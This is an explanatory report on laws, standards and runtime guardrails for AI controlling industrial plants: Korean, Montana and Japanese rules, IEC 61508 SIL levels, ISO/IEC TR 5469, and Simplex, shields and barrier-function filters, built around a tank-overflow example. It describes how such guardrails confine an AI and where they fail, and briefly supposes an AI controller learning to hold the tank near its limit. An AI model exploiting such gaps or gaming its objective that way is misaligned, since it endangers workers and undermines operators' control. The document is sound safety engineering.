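The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal duties. A plant cannot easily get certified instead, because according to the agencies the current international standards for AI mostly suit office IT.

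### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, makes explanation a legal duty. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI regime, meaning one that regulates AI across sectors.

The heaviest duties concern "high-impact AI". A system must pass two tests to count: it must be able to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and it must have a use on the Act's list. In the translation by the US research centre CSET, CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the industrial uses on the list are:

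- the supply of energy
- the production of drinking water
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities

Manufacturing is not on the list, though a presidential decree can add other areas. The tank's inflow controller could be high-impact AI if the tank holds drinking water. For a tank of flammable solvent at a chemical plant, the controller falls outside both the listed uses and Annex III of the EU's AI Act.

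Article 34 requires businesses that supply high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documents. They must also have a plan for explaining the AI's final result, the main criteria behind that result and, in outline, the training data. The supplier of the tank's controller might explain that the AI set the inflow to 0.04 m³/s because the level was low and forecast demand was high, and that it was trained on three years of readings at similar tanks.

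The duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible, and neither Article 34 nor the matching article of the enforcement decree defines that limit. Read literally, this limit favours opaque models, since a supplier has less to explain if nobody can interpret its model. In its guideline on suppliers' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, the Ministry of Science and ICT instead tells developers to take technical steps to make their AI more explainable, but it states that the guideline has no legal force.

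The guideline suggests explaining each result individually when it affects users' rights, and allows a general description of the system for less important outputs. A ministerial notice lets suppliers decide which matters users need explained. The guideline gives 60 days from a written request as an example of a deadline. That may be soon enough for an engineer investigating an overflow, but it is too late for an operator watching a tank that can fill in 15 minutes.

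A waterworks that buys the controller for its own tank seems to count as a user under the Act's definitions, so it would receive the explanation rather than have to provide one. The distinction between users and businesses with duties is unclear, though, because the guideline also calls for a business that only operates a purchased system to have a risk plan, which may be the developer's. The focus on users suits nuclear plants especially poorly. The Ministry of Science and ICT notes that an AI failure there would probably harm the general public more than the AI's users. It recommends planning protection with the public in mind, while acknowledging that this goes beyond the legal meaning of "user".

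The other two tools have less legal backing. Under the guideline, developers can provide for a safe stop or reduced operation after an error, but are not required to. The ministerial notice includes continuous monitoring for risks, but the Act lets the minister recommend compliance with the notice, not order it. Article 34 itself requires human oversight. According to the guideline, nobody has to watch the AI around the clock, but somebody must have the authority and clear criteria to intervene immediately. The enforcement decree requires suppliers to publish that person's name and contact details.

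Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives three grounds for fines: failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact AI, failing to appoint a local representative where the Act requires one, and ignoring a corrective order. Failing to provide an explanation is not one of them, so before fining a supplier for it, the ministry would have to investigate, order the supplier to explain and find that it had not obeyed. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* converts to about $21,000. DLA Piper's law firm summary, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, explains that the ministry can also order a supplier to suspend the breach. For a company that sells plant controls, a suspension could cost far more than the fine.

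Even this is mostly theoretical for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, which is still running in December 2026. According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, the ministry also planned to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. An overflow that hurt nobody would probably not be investigated.

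Critics quoted by Financial News (2026) object that the Act has no provisions for physical AI (AI that acts through machines) and that its definition of high-impact AI is vague. Both complaints matter for plants. The supplier of the tank's controller has to judge whether its product can affect safety "significantly" when an independent trip backs it up. The EU's definition of a safety component creates the same difficulty.

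### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

The United States has mostly left AI to individual regulators instead of passing a national law, as noted in *原子力分野における人工知能の動向に係る調査報告*, a survey by 宮﨑, 野口 and colleagues at Japan's nuclear regulator. Some states have passed their own laws, though, and Montana has a rule specifically for infrastructure that AI controls.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, requires deployers to develop a reasonable risk management policy when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. When developing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the NIST AI risk management framework or a standard that the Act cites as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001.

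The duty falls on the plant, whereas South Korea's falls mainly on suppliers. The plant has to write the policy "after deploying the system", so it can run the AI before any policy exists. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy, names no body to check it and sets no penalty for failing to write one. It also does not require explanations, logs or monitoring.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the tank's controller. An AI system is critical only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act does not define that term, so choosing a flow rate may or may not qualify. The Act also excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task, and a supplier could argue that adjusting an inflow is such a task.

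The first version of the bill required a "capability to disable the artificial intelligence system's control over the infrastructure" and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An early text from the Montana Legislature (2025) also required deployers to review and test their policies every year and to include a fallback for running the facility without AI. Lawmakers removed all of these requirements. Eight months after the governor signed the Act, the nine agencies recommended that plants adopt many of these measures.

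The rest of the Act could make it harder to bring the guardrail back. It requires state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing, including algorithms and sensors, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's examples of such an interest include ensuring that an AI-controlled facility has a risk management policy, but not that it has a shutdown switch. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still argue that preventing accidents qualifies, and the legislature can amend the Act. But a state agency or county that wanted to require a fallback would have to be ready to defend the requirement under this test.

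### Japan's guidelines for petroleum and chemical plants

Japan's guidance covers petroleum complexes, a kind of site that South Korea's list omits. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, explains how a company can decide how reliable its AI needs to be and then show that it is reliable enough. The three ministries are responsible for industry, fire safety and labour. One plant owner had told them that it could trust AI only with non-critical facilities, and that these might not need maintenance anyway.

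Under this method, the company first states what the whole system must achieve. It then turns this into targets for the AI component, with one of four levels for avoiding risk (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1) and one of three for performance (0, 1 or 2). These levels determine how strict the company must be about the data, the model and maintaining the model once it is in use.

The guidelines give the example of an AI system that looks for signs of trouble 20 minutes to a few days ahead. The plant needs alerts early enough to act on, but not so many that operators spend their time checking them. The AI must therefore miss as few real signs as possible, detect them by a set time and make few misjudgements. The guidelines assign the system level 0.1 for risk avoidance and level 1 for performance, which require the lowest of three grades of internal quality. At that grade, the training data must sample normal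 operation thoroughly but need not include any abnormal operation. This is practical because a well-run plant has few failures to learn from, but the company may have little evidence about missed signs, which matter most for safety.

The four other uses in the guidelines are predicting the thickness of pipe walls, inspecting pipes from images, diagnosing worn equipment and optimising operation. Both of the tank's AI systems fit these uses, because the pump predictor diagnoses equipment and the inflow controller optimises operation. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition also explains how the method relates to two established safety techniques, HAZOP and FMEA. HAZOP is a systematic search for ways a process could deviate from its design, and FMEA is a similar search for ways components could fail.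 A plant that already uses them can treat a wrong AI output as another deviation to analyse.

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) summarises seven cases in which companies tried the method, including operation optimisers from ENEOS with Preferred Networks and from Yokogawa Electric with JSR. These cases show that companies can complete the assessment, but not that it prevents accidents.

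The guidelines offer a method and a template for recording the results, but no regulator approves them. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*, Japan's general *AI Guidelines for Business*, whose latest version dates from 31 March 2026, also rely on voluntary measures.

| Regime | What it asks for | Binding? | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Human involvement in active control, fallback thresholds, logs, no standing access to the plant | No | The plant itself | Nothing under the guidance |
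| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Explanations where technically feasible, risk management, user protection, human oversight | Yes, mainly for suppliers of high-impact AI | The science ministry, for now only in exceptional cases | An order to stop or correct; up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| Montana, Right to Compute Act | A written risk management policy | Yes, for deployers | The Act names nobody | The Act sets no penalty |
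| Japan, plant-safety guidelines | Graded quality targets for the AI, with records | No | The plant owner and its vendor | Nothing under the guidelines |

### How advice becomes binding

A plant can make much of the voluntary advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into the purchase contract, as CISA and its partners recommend. They say the contract should require the vendor to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models run, and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should also give the plant control over switching AI features off and specify when it can do so. If the AI runs in the cloud, they recommend clauses on security responsibilities, incident response and audits.

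The reporting clause may be the most valuable of these. Suppose the same model of controller nearly overflows another customer's tank, but a trip stops it. The AI Act would not require a report of this near miss, but the clause would require the vendor to warn the owner of this tank. A contract can also strengthen a weak legal duty. Under South Korea's decree, a business that builds on another company's AI may ask the developer for the material it needs to meet its duties. The developer need only try to cooperate, but a contract can oblige it to do so. Japan's guidelines can be used in contracts too, since the ministries wrote them partly to help owners tell vendors what they require, and an owner can copy a quality level directly into a specification.

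Contracts can enforce only so much. Normally only the parties can enforce them, so an injured worker or a flooded neighbour may have no claim under the clause. A small waterworks may also lack the bargaining power to get such a clause from a large vendor. Some of the most important advice, such as keeping a person involved in active control, is about the plant's own conduct, and a contract with the vendor does not oblige the plant to follow it.

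Under Article 35 of South Korea's Act, suppliers of high-impact AI must only make an effort to assess its impact on fundamental rights. But public bodies that want to use such AI must give priority to products that have been assessed, as the guideline *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026) sets out. A company that hopes to sell to municipal waterworks therefore has a commercial reason to carry out the assessment. The assessment covers rights, however, and need not test the equipment.

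Legislators can also refer to voluntary documents in binding law, as Montana does with the NIST framework. The effect depends on the verb the law uses. Montana requires deployers to "consider" the framework, so a deployer that reads it and gives sensible reasons for departing from it has arguably complied.

Sector regulators have a role where a general AI law accepts compliance with other rules. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements as meeting the state's duty, and does not say that the plan must mention AI. A facility with a demanding federal regulator could therefore face strict checks, while another might comply with a plan written before it had any AI. South Korea's law is stricter, because a supplier can rely on another law only if it has taken measures under that law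 equivalent to those in Article 34. The enforcement decree lists which measures count.

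## Safety standards and what test hours can show

The laws and guidance described so far mostly leave companies to decide how often a safeguard may fail, but functional safety standards set numerical limits. The basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. Industry-specific standards based on it include IEC 61511 for process plants. Engineers first work out what can go wrong and how much risk is tolerable, then how much each safety function must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

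### The four integrity levels

The limits depend on how often the plant needs the function. The tank's trip is idle almost all the time, so its limit applies to the chance that it fails when the level gets too high. IEC 61508 calls this low-demand operation, which covers only functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. For functions that work more often or continuously, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

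| Level | Low demand: chance of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Fewer than one per 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Fewer than one per million hours |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than one per 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than one per 100 million hours |

The draft of the next edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) does not allow a single system to target a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands or one per billion hours. IEC considers these the lowest rates that relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

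Such figures suit parts that wear out at random, like a valve spring. Software failures are systematic, which means they have a definite cause in the design or procedures and recur in the same circumstances. IEC accepts that nobody can generally quantify the probability of such failures. The standard instead prescribes ways to avoid and control them, and a company that has met every requirement may claim the target figure. A software SIL therefore depends largely on following procedures, even though it looks like a measurement. A trained model's errors are also systematic. If a camera-based level reader mistakes foam for liquid, it will probably do so every time the tank foams.

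### How TR 5469 classifies AI

Established safety standards hardly deal with AI, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, to help developers in the meantime. It covers three cases, each of which could arise on the tank:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that reads the level and closes the inlet valve
- a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment, such as the existing trip
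- AI that helps to design a safety function, such as a tool that writes the trip's program, which then runs without any AI

The report contains guidance but no requirements. It may still carry legal weight, because courts treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice (Ladkin, 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*).

ISO/IEC sorts AI into six levels by how a plant uses it, and also sorts it by how well engineers can assess the technology.

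| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | Camera that reads the level for the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Model that diagnoses wear in the trip's valve |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that decides automatically | Tool that writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Development tool for a function that does not | Tool that helps to design the operator's alarm display |
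| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Inflow controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated, so unable to affect it | Pump predictor that only reads data |

The second scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand, using existing safety standards. Existing standards only partly cover class II, but engineers can identify further methods to cover the rest. For class III, they know of no adequate methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code library that runs a neural network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III.

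Existing methods are enough for class I at every usage level, and for every class at level D. Class II needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C. ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for class III at those levels when it published the report.

The tank's inflow controller is outside the trip, but the trip has to act each time the controller overfills the tank. ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, so an opaque controller is still a concern even with a separate trip. The plant must either find methods that make the controller class II or restrict it so tightly that it cannot make the trip act more often.

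Learning during operation is possible only at level D. ISO/IEC reasons that a model which keeps learning drifts from the behaviour engineers tested. Ladkin objects that the report does not fit adaptive controllers, because it treats AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software queries, whereas an adaptive controller issues commands itself. His example is a neural network that NASA flew on a research aircraft, which adjusted the control commands and kept learning in flight. The wording he quotes differs from the published text, which describes a model and its parameters and fits a controller better. His objection still has merit, because the classification allows an adaptive controller only if it is segregated.

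ISO/IEC describes arrangements for conventional protection around AI, which a plant can combine. A monitor can switch to a simpler controller or cut the power. A supervisor can confine the AI to a safe range of actions, as a safety filter does. Several AI models can also vote, though models trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes. Any arrangement has to act while the system can still reach the safe state.

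### The standards in preparation

The British standards body BSI says AI and functional-safety experts are jointly writing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that will follow TR 5469. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three cases, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice. Part 3 will give examples, and ISO/IEC records show that the comment period on its draft closed in April 2026. None of the parts appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

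The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development and gives no result. *Standards Development*, a notice from an industry group called the 61508 Association, predicts publication in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. It mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against using it for that at SIL 2 and above.

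The 2025 draft extends the standard to AI. It covers class I technology on its own and class II technology only in combination with TS 22440, and it excludes class III software. If the new edition is published before TS 22440 is final, developers of class II systems will have to follow an unfinished specification.

### What failure-free hours prove

If engineers cannot analyse a model's internal workings, they can run it and count failures. A short calculation shows how much they can conclude from a run without failures.

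Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when λ*T* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, or when λ is about 3/*T*. If the true rate were that high or higher, *T* hours would pass without a failure at most 5% of the time. After *T* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*. The same rule applies to the 300 successful tests of the trip, giving an upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%.

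The SIL 2 limit for continuous operation is one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a system meets it requires *T* = 3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one machine. Each level requires ten times as many hours as the one below, so SIL 1 takes 34 years and SIL 4 more than 34,000.

The test is also hard to pass. A machine that just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, and even one with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

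Pooling test hours helps if the machines work in similar conditions and run the same unchanged model. A hundred machines collect 3 million hours in 3.4 years. But the pooled result limits only the average failure rate. If the hundred machines have a combined rate below one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, the average per machine is below one per million hours, yet a single machine in an unusually harsh plant could account for nearly all of the failures and fail dangerously about every 14 months. Identical software also undermines the assumption that failures are independent, since one unforeseen condition, such as a faulty software update to the level sensors, can make all hundred copies fail on the same day.

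The value of test hours depends on the situations they cover. Running a tank near 5 m for 30,000 hours provides very little evidence of how the controller behaves at 8.7 m. ISO/IEC says more generally that statistics hold only if the test data resemble the data in use. It suggests including rare but harmful events in the test data more often than they occur in practice. Engineers then have to correct for this before they quote a failure rate.

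For a system that detects people, ISO/IEC derives the size of the test database from the target failure rate and the confidence required. Supporting a limit of one miss per 1,000 people takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. In a couple of minutes, a camera can record 3,000 frames of one worker crossing an aisle, but those frames count for little more than a single encounter.

#### Retraining restarts the count

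Each retraining produces a different model, so strictly speaking the count of hours goes back to zero. If the supplier retrains the controller every month, a hundred machines run for about 73,000 hours before the next change. That shows only that the rate is below 3 ÷ 73,000, or 41 per million hours, which is 41 times the SIL 2 limit. Showing within a month that the rate is below the limit would take about 4,100 machines.

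Hours from the old model still count if engineers can show that the new one is at least as safe in the same situations. ISO/IEC recommends regression validation, which means repeating earlier checks after a change. The software part of the new IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, according to IEC (2026). For the tank, engineers can feed the logged levels into the new controller and compare its commands with the old ones. This shows what the new controller would have done at each moment, but engineers also need a model of the tank to work out how the level would then have changed.

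The trip's 300 tests remain valid however often the supplier retrains the controller, provided that nobody alters the trip. A plant loses this advantage if it puts AI inside the trip.

Some engineers doubt that counting failures is a sound way to assess safety software, and Ladkin calls the use of statistical techniques for this purpose controversial. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but its assumptions are hard to defend for software, which fails on particular inputs rather than at a steady rate.

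### Layers of protection and shared faults

Engineers combine several layers of protection and multiply together the probabilities that each one fails, so a single part of a plant usually doesn't have to meet the whole target alone.

Suppose the AI inflow controller makes one dangerous error a year, meaning one that would overfill the tank if nothing intervened. An alarm sounds, but the operators fail to respond in time in 1 case in 10. The trip fails in 1 case in 100. The expected number of overfills is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. The only fact about the AI needed for this calculation is how often it makes dangerous errors.

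That figure can change with a software update. If a retrained controller makes 20 dangerous errors a year, the result rises to 0.02 overfills a year. About two errors a year would then get past the operators and reach the trip, so it would no longer count as low-demand and the limits per hour would apply instead. An AI controller can also cause this without malfunctioning. If it learns to keep the tank as full as possible, it may hold the level at 8.7 m all day, where any small disturbance sets off the trip.

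The figure for the operators is also generous, since they have only 100 seconds to respond once the level reaches 8 m. If they never respond in time, overfills rise to 0.01 a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. So far the trip has had its own level sensor, but suppose it shares one with the controller and the alarm, and that about once in 20 years this sensor sticks at 5 m without anybody noticing. The controller keeps filling, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not activate. This fault alone can cause about 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 overfills a year, 50 times the figure for all three layers together. A better valve or more operator training would not reduce it.

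Separate sensors remove most of this risk, but may not remove all of it. Two sensors of the same make, in the same foaming liquid, may stick at the same time. If 5% of the sticking faults affect both, those shared faults cause 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 overfills a year, more than the 0.001 that the simple multiplication gives. A different type of sensor for the trip protects better than a second copy. According to IEC's list of changes, the new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such common-cause failures to its hardware part.

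AI adds more ways for faults to be shared. If the plant estimates the level with a trained model and sends the estimate to both the controller and the trip, an error in the model affects both, as a fault in a shared sensor would. Two models can also be less independent than they look on a diagram. ISO/IEC recommends varying the teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, and checking how independent a monitor is if it also uses AI.

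### Whether AI belongs inside safety functions

For the tank, it is easy to argue for keeping AI out of the trip. A float switch detects the level directly, engineers know how it fails, and a few hundred tests cover most of its job. A neural network doing the same work from camera images would have several problems that ISO/IEC describes. Only the training data specifies its behaviour, so testers cannot trace what it does back to a stated requirement. Training data added to address one hazard can change how the model responds to another. The usual tests, which follow the structure of the code, reveal little about a trained network.

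KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that deep learning is too complex to describe in full, which makes a full evaluation difficult. Ladkin likewise holds that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose inner workings are hard to analyse.

Standards committees have mostly avoided AI in safety-critical functions. The ISO report on machine learning in machinery does not address safety systems that contain AI, such as safety-related sensors, according to AI Standards Hub's summary (2021). According to iTeh's *Railway Applications*, railway engineers plan to amend their software standard to acknowledge the potential of AI, but only in areas that are not safety-critical.

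The case for allowing AI is strongest where no conventional device can do the job. A laser scanner on a forklift can detect an obstacle but cannot tell a person from a stack of boxes. In a narrow aisle, it either stops the truck constantly, which tempts staff to disable it, or covers too small an area to help. A camera with a trained model can make the truck brake specifically for people.

Opponents reply that nobody can specify what a person looks like. ISO/IEC concedes the difficulty, noting that a list of expected pedestrians might omit somebody in a wheelchair. It also describes a partial answer from existing standards for protective sensors, which divide person detection into smaller functions, such as returning a value within a set tolerance for a certain number of pixels. Engineers can test these functions whatever the underlying technology, but passing the tests does not establish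 that the model will recognise everyone.

The more risk reduction a plant claims for the AI, the more evidence it needs. Suppose that, without automatic braking, a driver would hit an unseen colleague once a year. A braking system that misses 1 person in 20 cuts this to one collision in 20 years. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 20 takes about 60 independent encounters without a miss. A careful engineer would want another 60 for each of three harder conditions: poor light, crouching workers and people half hidden by a load. All of this takes a few weeks. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000, the limit for SIL 4, takes 30,000 encounters in each condition.

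A blanket ban therefore looks too strict for modest claims, but testing cannot support very high claims for a trained model. A plant would do better to ask what would protect people without the AI. The tank has a working float switch, while the forklift may have only the driver's attention.

A middle course is to use AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable, which ISO/IEC includes in its level C. The forklift could keep a low speed limit and a bumper that stops it on contact, and have the AI brake earlier. The plant would leave the AI out of its safety calculation. This works only while the other measures stay in place, and after years without a collision, a manager may be tempted to raise the speed limit.

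European law permits self-evolving AI in a machine's safety functions, subject to a check by a notified body. Until TS 22440 is finished, this family of standards gives assessors of class II systems guidance, in TR 5469, but no requirements to check those systems against.

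## Mathematical guarantees for guardrails

A proof about a guardrail covers every command the AI could issue, so it does not depend on counting failure-free hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers need not repeat such a proof when they change the main controller, and that a more complex controller does not make the proof harder.

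The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turning F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot.

### From a limit to a set of safe states

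A process can be within its limits even when no control action can keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, that has not hit anything yet. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states, the safe set, from which the controls can keep the process within its limits indefinitely. This property is called invariance, meaning that a process that starts in the set stays in it.

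The tank's limit is 9 m, and every level up to that would be safe if the inflow could stop instantly. Suppose the plant fits a slower inlet valve, which takes 60 seconds to close instead of the 20 seconds assumed so far for the whole trip. If the level is 8.9 m at full inflow, the liquid will pass 9 m before the valve has closed.

Four designs keep a process inside a safe set. They differ in how engineers describe the set and in what happens at its edge.

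| Design | How engineers describe the safe states | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | States from which a simple, verified controller can recover | That controller takes over |
| Shield | States from which the plant can go on obeying a list of written rules | The shield blocks or replaces the command |
| Control barrier function | A formula that is positive inside the set | The filter trims the command gradually |
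| Predictive safety filter | States from which a backup plan exists | The filter changes the command as little as possible, or follows the plan |

### Simplex

Simplex began as a software design for process control in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the baseline controller only has to maintain or restore safety. On the tank, it can close the inlet valve.

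Engineers would set up the switch in three steps:

1. They work out the recoverable states. Closing the valve takes 60 seconds, during which the level rises by at most 0.6 m, so the tank is recoverable up to 8.4 m.
2. They subtract a margin for what can happen between two checks. A common method, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes, uses the fastest possible change and the time between checks. With a check every 10 seconds, the margin is 0.1 m.
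3. They program the decision module to pass the AI's command at levels up to 8.3 m and to close the valve above that.

If the level is at most 8.3 m at one check, it is at most 8.4 m at the next, and closing the valve then keeps it at or below 9 m, whatever the AI commands. Like the earlier proof for the trip, this proof depends on the maximum inflow, the closing time and a correct level reading.

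The guarantee also assumes that the decision module and the baseline controller run at every check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module, the guarantee no longer holds. A plant that runs the AI and the decision module on the same computer has this risk.

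For a complicated process, even the baseline controller can be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require verifying it. The decision module always stores one sequence of commands that it has checked will keep the plant safe indefinitely. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a new sequence that begins with the AI's command. If the new sequence passes the check, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the plant follows the stored sequence.

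Mehmood and colleagues prove safety by induction. The first stored sequence is safe, and only a safe sequence can replace it, so the stored sequence is safe at every step. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a module that rejects every proposal is also safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency, which shows that the AI keeps control throughout if each of its commands leaves a way back to safety, the baseline controller always finds a way back, and the decision module always recognises it. Both theorems depend on an accurate model, because the module checks a sequence by predicting its effects.

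### Shields

Some rules concern order and duration as well as levels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They also supply a coarse, finite-state model of the plant.

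An algorithm then treats the rules and the model as a game in which the plant always makes the worst possible move. It finds every state from which the shield can ensure the rules are kept, whatever the plant does later. While the plant runs, the shield blocks any command that would lead out of those states, either by giving the AI a list of safe commands or by correcting the AI's choice afterwards.

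Suppose the tank's pump must run for at least 60 seconds once it starts, to protect its motor, and delivers at least 0.05 m³/s while running. Each start then raises the level by at least 0.3 m when the outlet is shut. Starting the pump at 8.8 m breaks no rule at that moment, but within a minute either the level passes 9 m or the pump stops too early. The algorithm finds this conflict in advance, so the shield blocks any start above 8.7 m.

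The guarantee covers the AI both during and after learning, whatever the learning method. It holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real plant can do. If the pump can surge to 0.12 m³/s but the model stops at 0.1, the algorithm has not accounted for the higher flows, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) applies a related method to industrial controllers (PLCs) that malware may have infected. Its example is a simulated water-treatment plant with three tanks and a monitor between each PLC and the equipment. One rule requires the PLC to send a close command within a set number of its cycles after a request to open the valve between two tanks. That number is far lower than the number of cycles it takes to overflow the receiving tank. If the PLC does not send the command in time, the monitor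 sends it.

The monitors provably prevent violations, leave correct behaviour alone and never cause the controllers to hang. The proof assumes that each monitor is a separate device without internet or USB access, and that the sensor readings are genuine. Counting cycles is a crude substitute for measuring the tank's level, because a count that is safe for a nearly empty tank is too high for one that is already half full.

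### Control barrier functions

The Simplex switch on the tank is abrupt: full inflow is acceptable at 8.3 m and none is acceptable just above it. A control barrier function produces a gradual limit instead. It is a formula that is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge, and the filter does not let its value fall too quickly. For the tank, the natural choice is the remaining gap, 9 − *L*, where *L* is the level in metres. The barrier condition is then

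net inflow ÷ area ≤ *a*(9 − *L*)

where *a* is a number that engineers choose. With *a* = 0.01 per second and an area of 10 m², the limits are as follows:

| Level | Remaining gap | Highest net inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1 m | 0.1 m³/s |
| 8.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.05 m³/s |
| 8.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.01 m³/s |
| 9 m | 0 | 0 |

Net inflow is inflow minus outflow. At 8.5 m, with 0.02 m³/s draining out, the AI may pump in up to 0.07 m³/s. If the AI's command exceeds the limit, the filter reduces it to the limit, the closest permitted value. Below 8 m the filter never intervenes, because the pump cannot exceed 0.1 m³/s.

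To prove that the tank cannot overfill, let *g* be the gap between the level and 9 m. Under the condition, *g* shrinks by no more than *a* × *g* per second, so after *t* seconds it is at least *g*(0) × e^(−*at*), where *g*(0) is the gap at the start. This bound is always positive, so the level can approach 9 m but never reach it. If the level starts at 8 m, the gap is at least 0.37 m after 100 seconds and 0.05 m after 300 seconds.

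The main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) generalises this by showing that if a valid barrier function exists, the controls can keep the process in the safe set. Validity is a demanding requirement because in every state of the set, at least one available command must satisfy the condition. For the tank, the pump must also change its flow almost immediately.

Because a real filter acts at intervals, it must also ensure that the barrier's value does not fall by more than its current value in one step (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). For the tank, this requires an interval of at most 1 ÷ *a*, or 100 seconds. If the filter ran every 200 seconds, it would permit 0.1 m³/s at 8 m, and the level would reach 10 m by the next check.

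### Predictive safety filters

A barrier function is easy to write down for one tank but much harder for a process with many interacting variables. One alternative is to compute the largest safe set on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 100 points for the tank and a trillion for a process with six variables.

A predictive safety filter never describes the whole set. It only searches for a safe way out of the present situation:

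1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The filter calculates a plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal. The plan must respect all the limits and end in a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the process safe indefinitely.
3. The plant carries out the first command, and the filter stores the rest of the plan.
4. At the next step, the filter looks for a new plan. If it cannot find one, the plant follows the stored plan.

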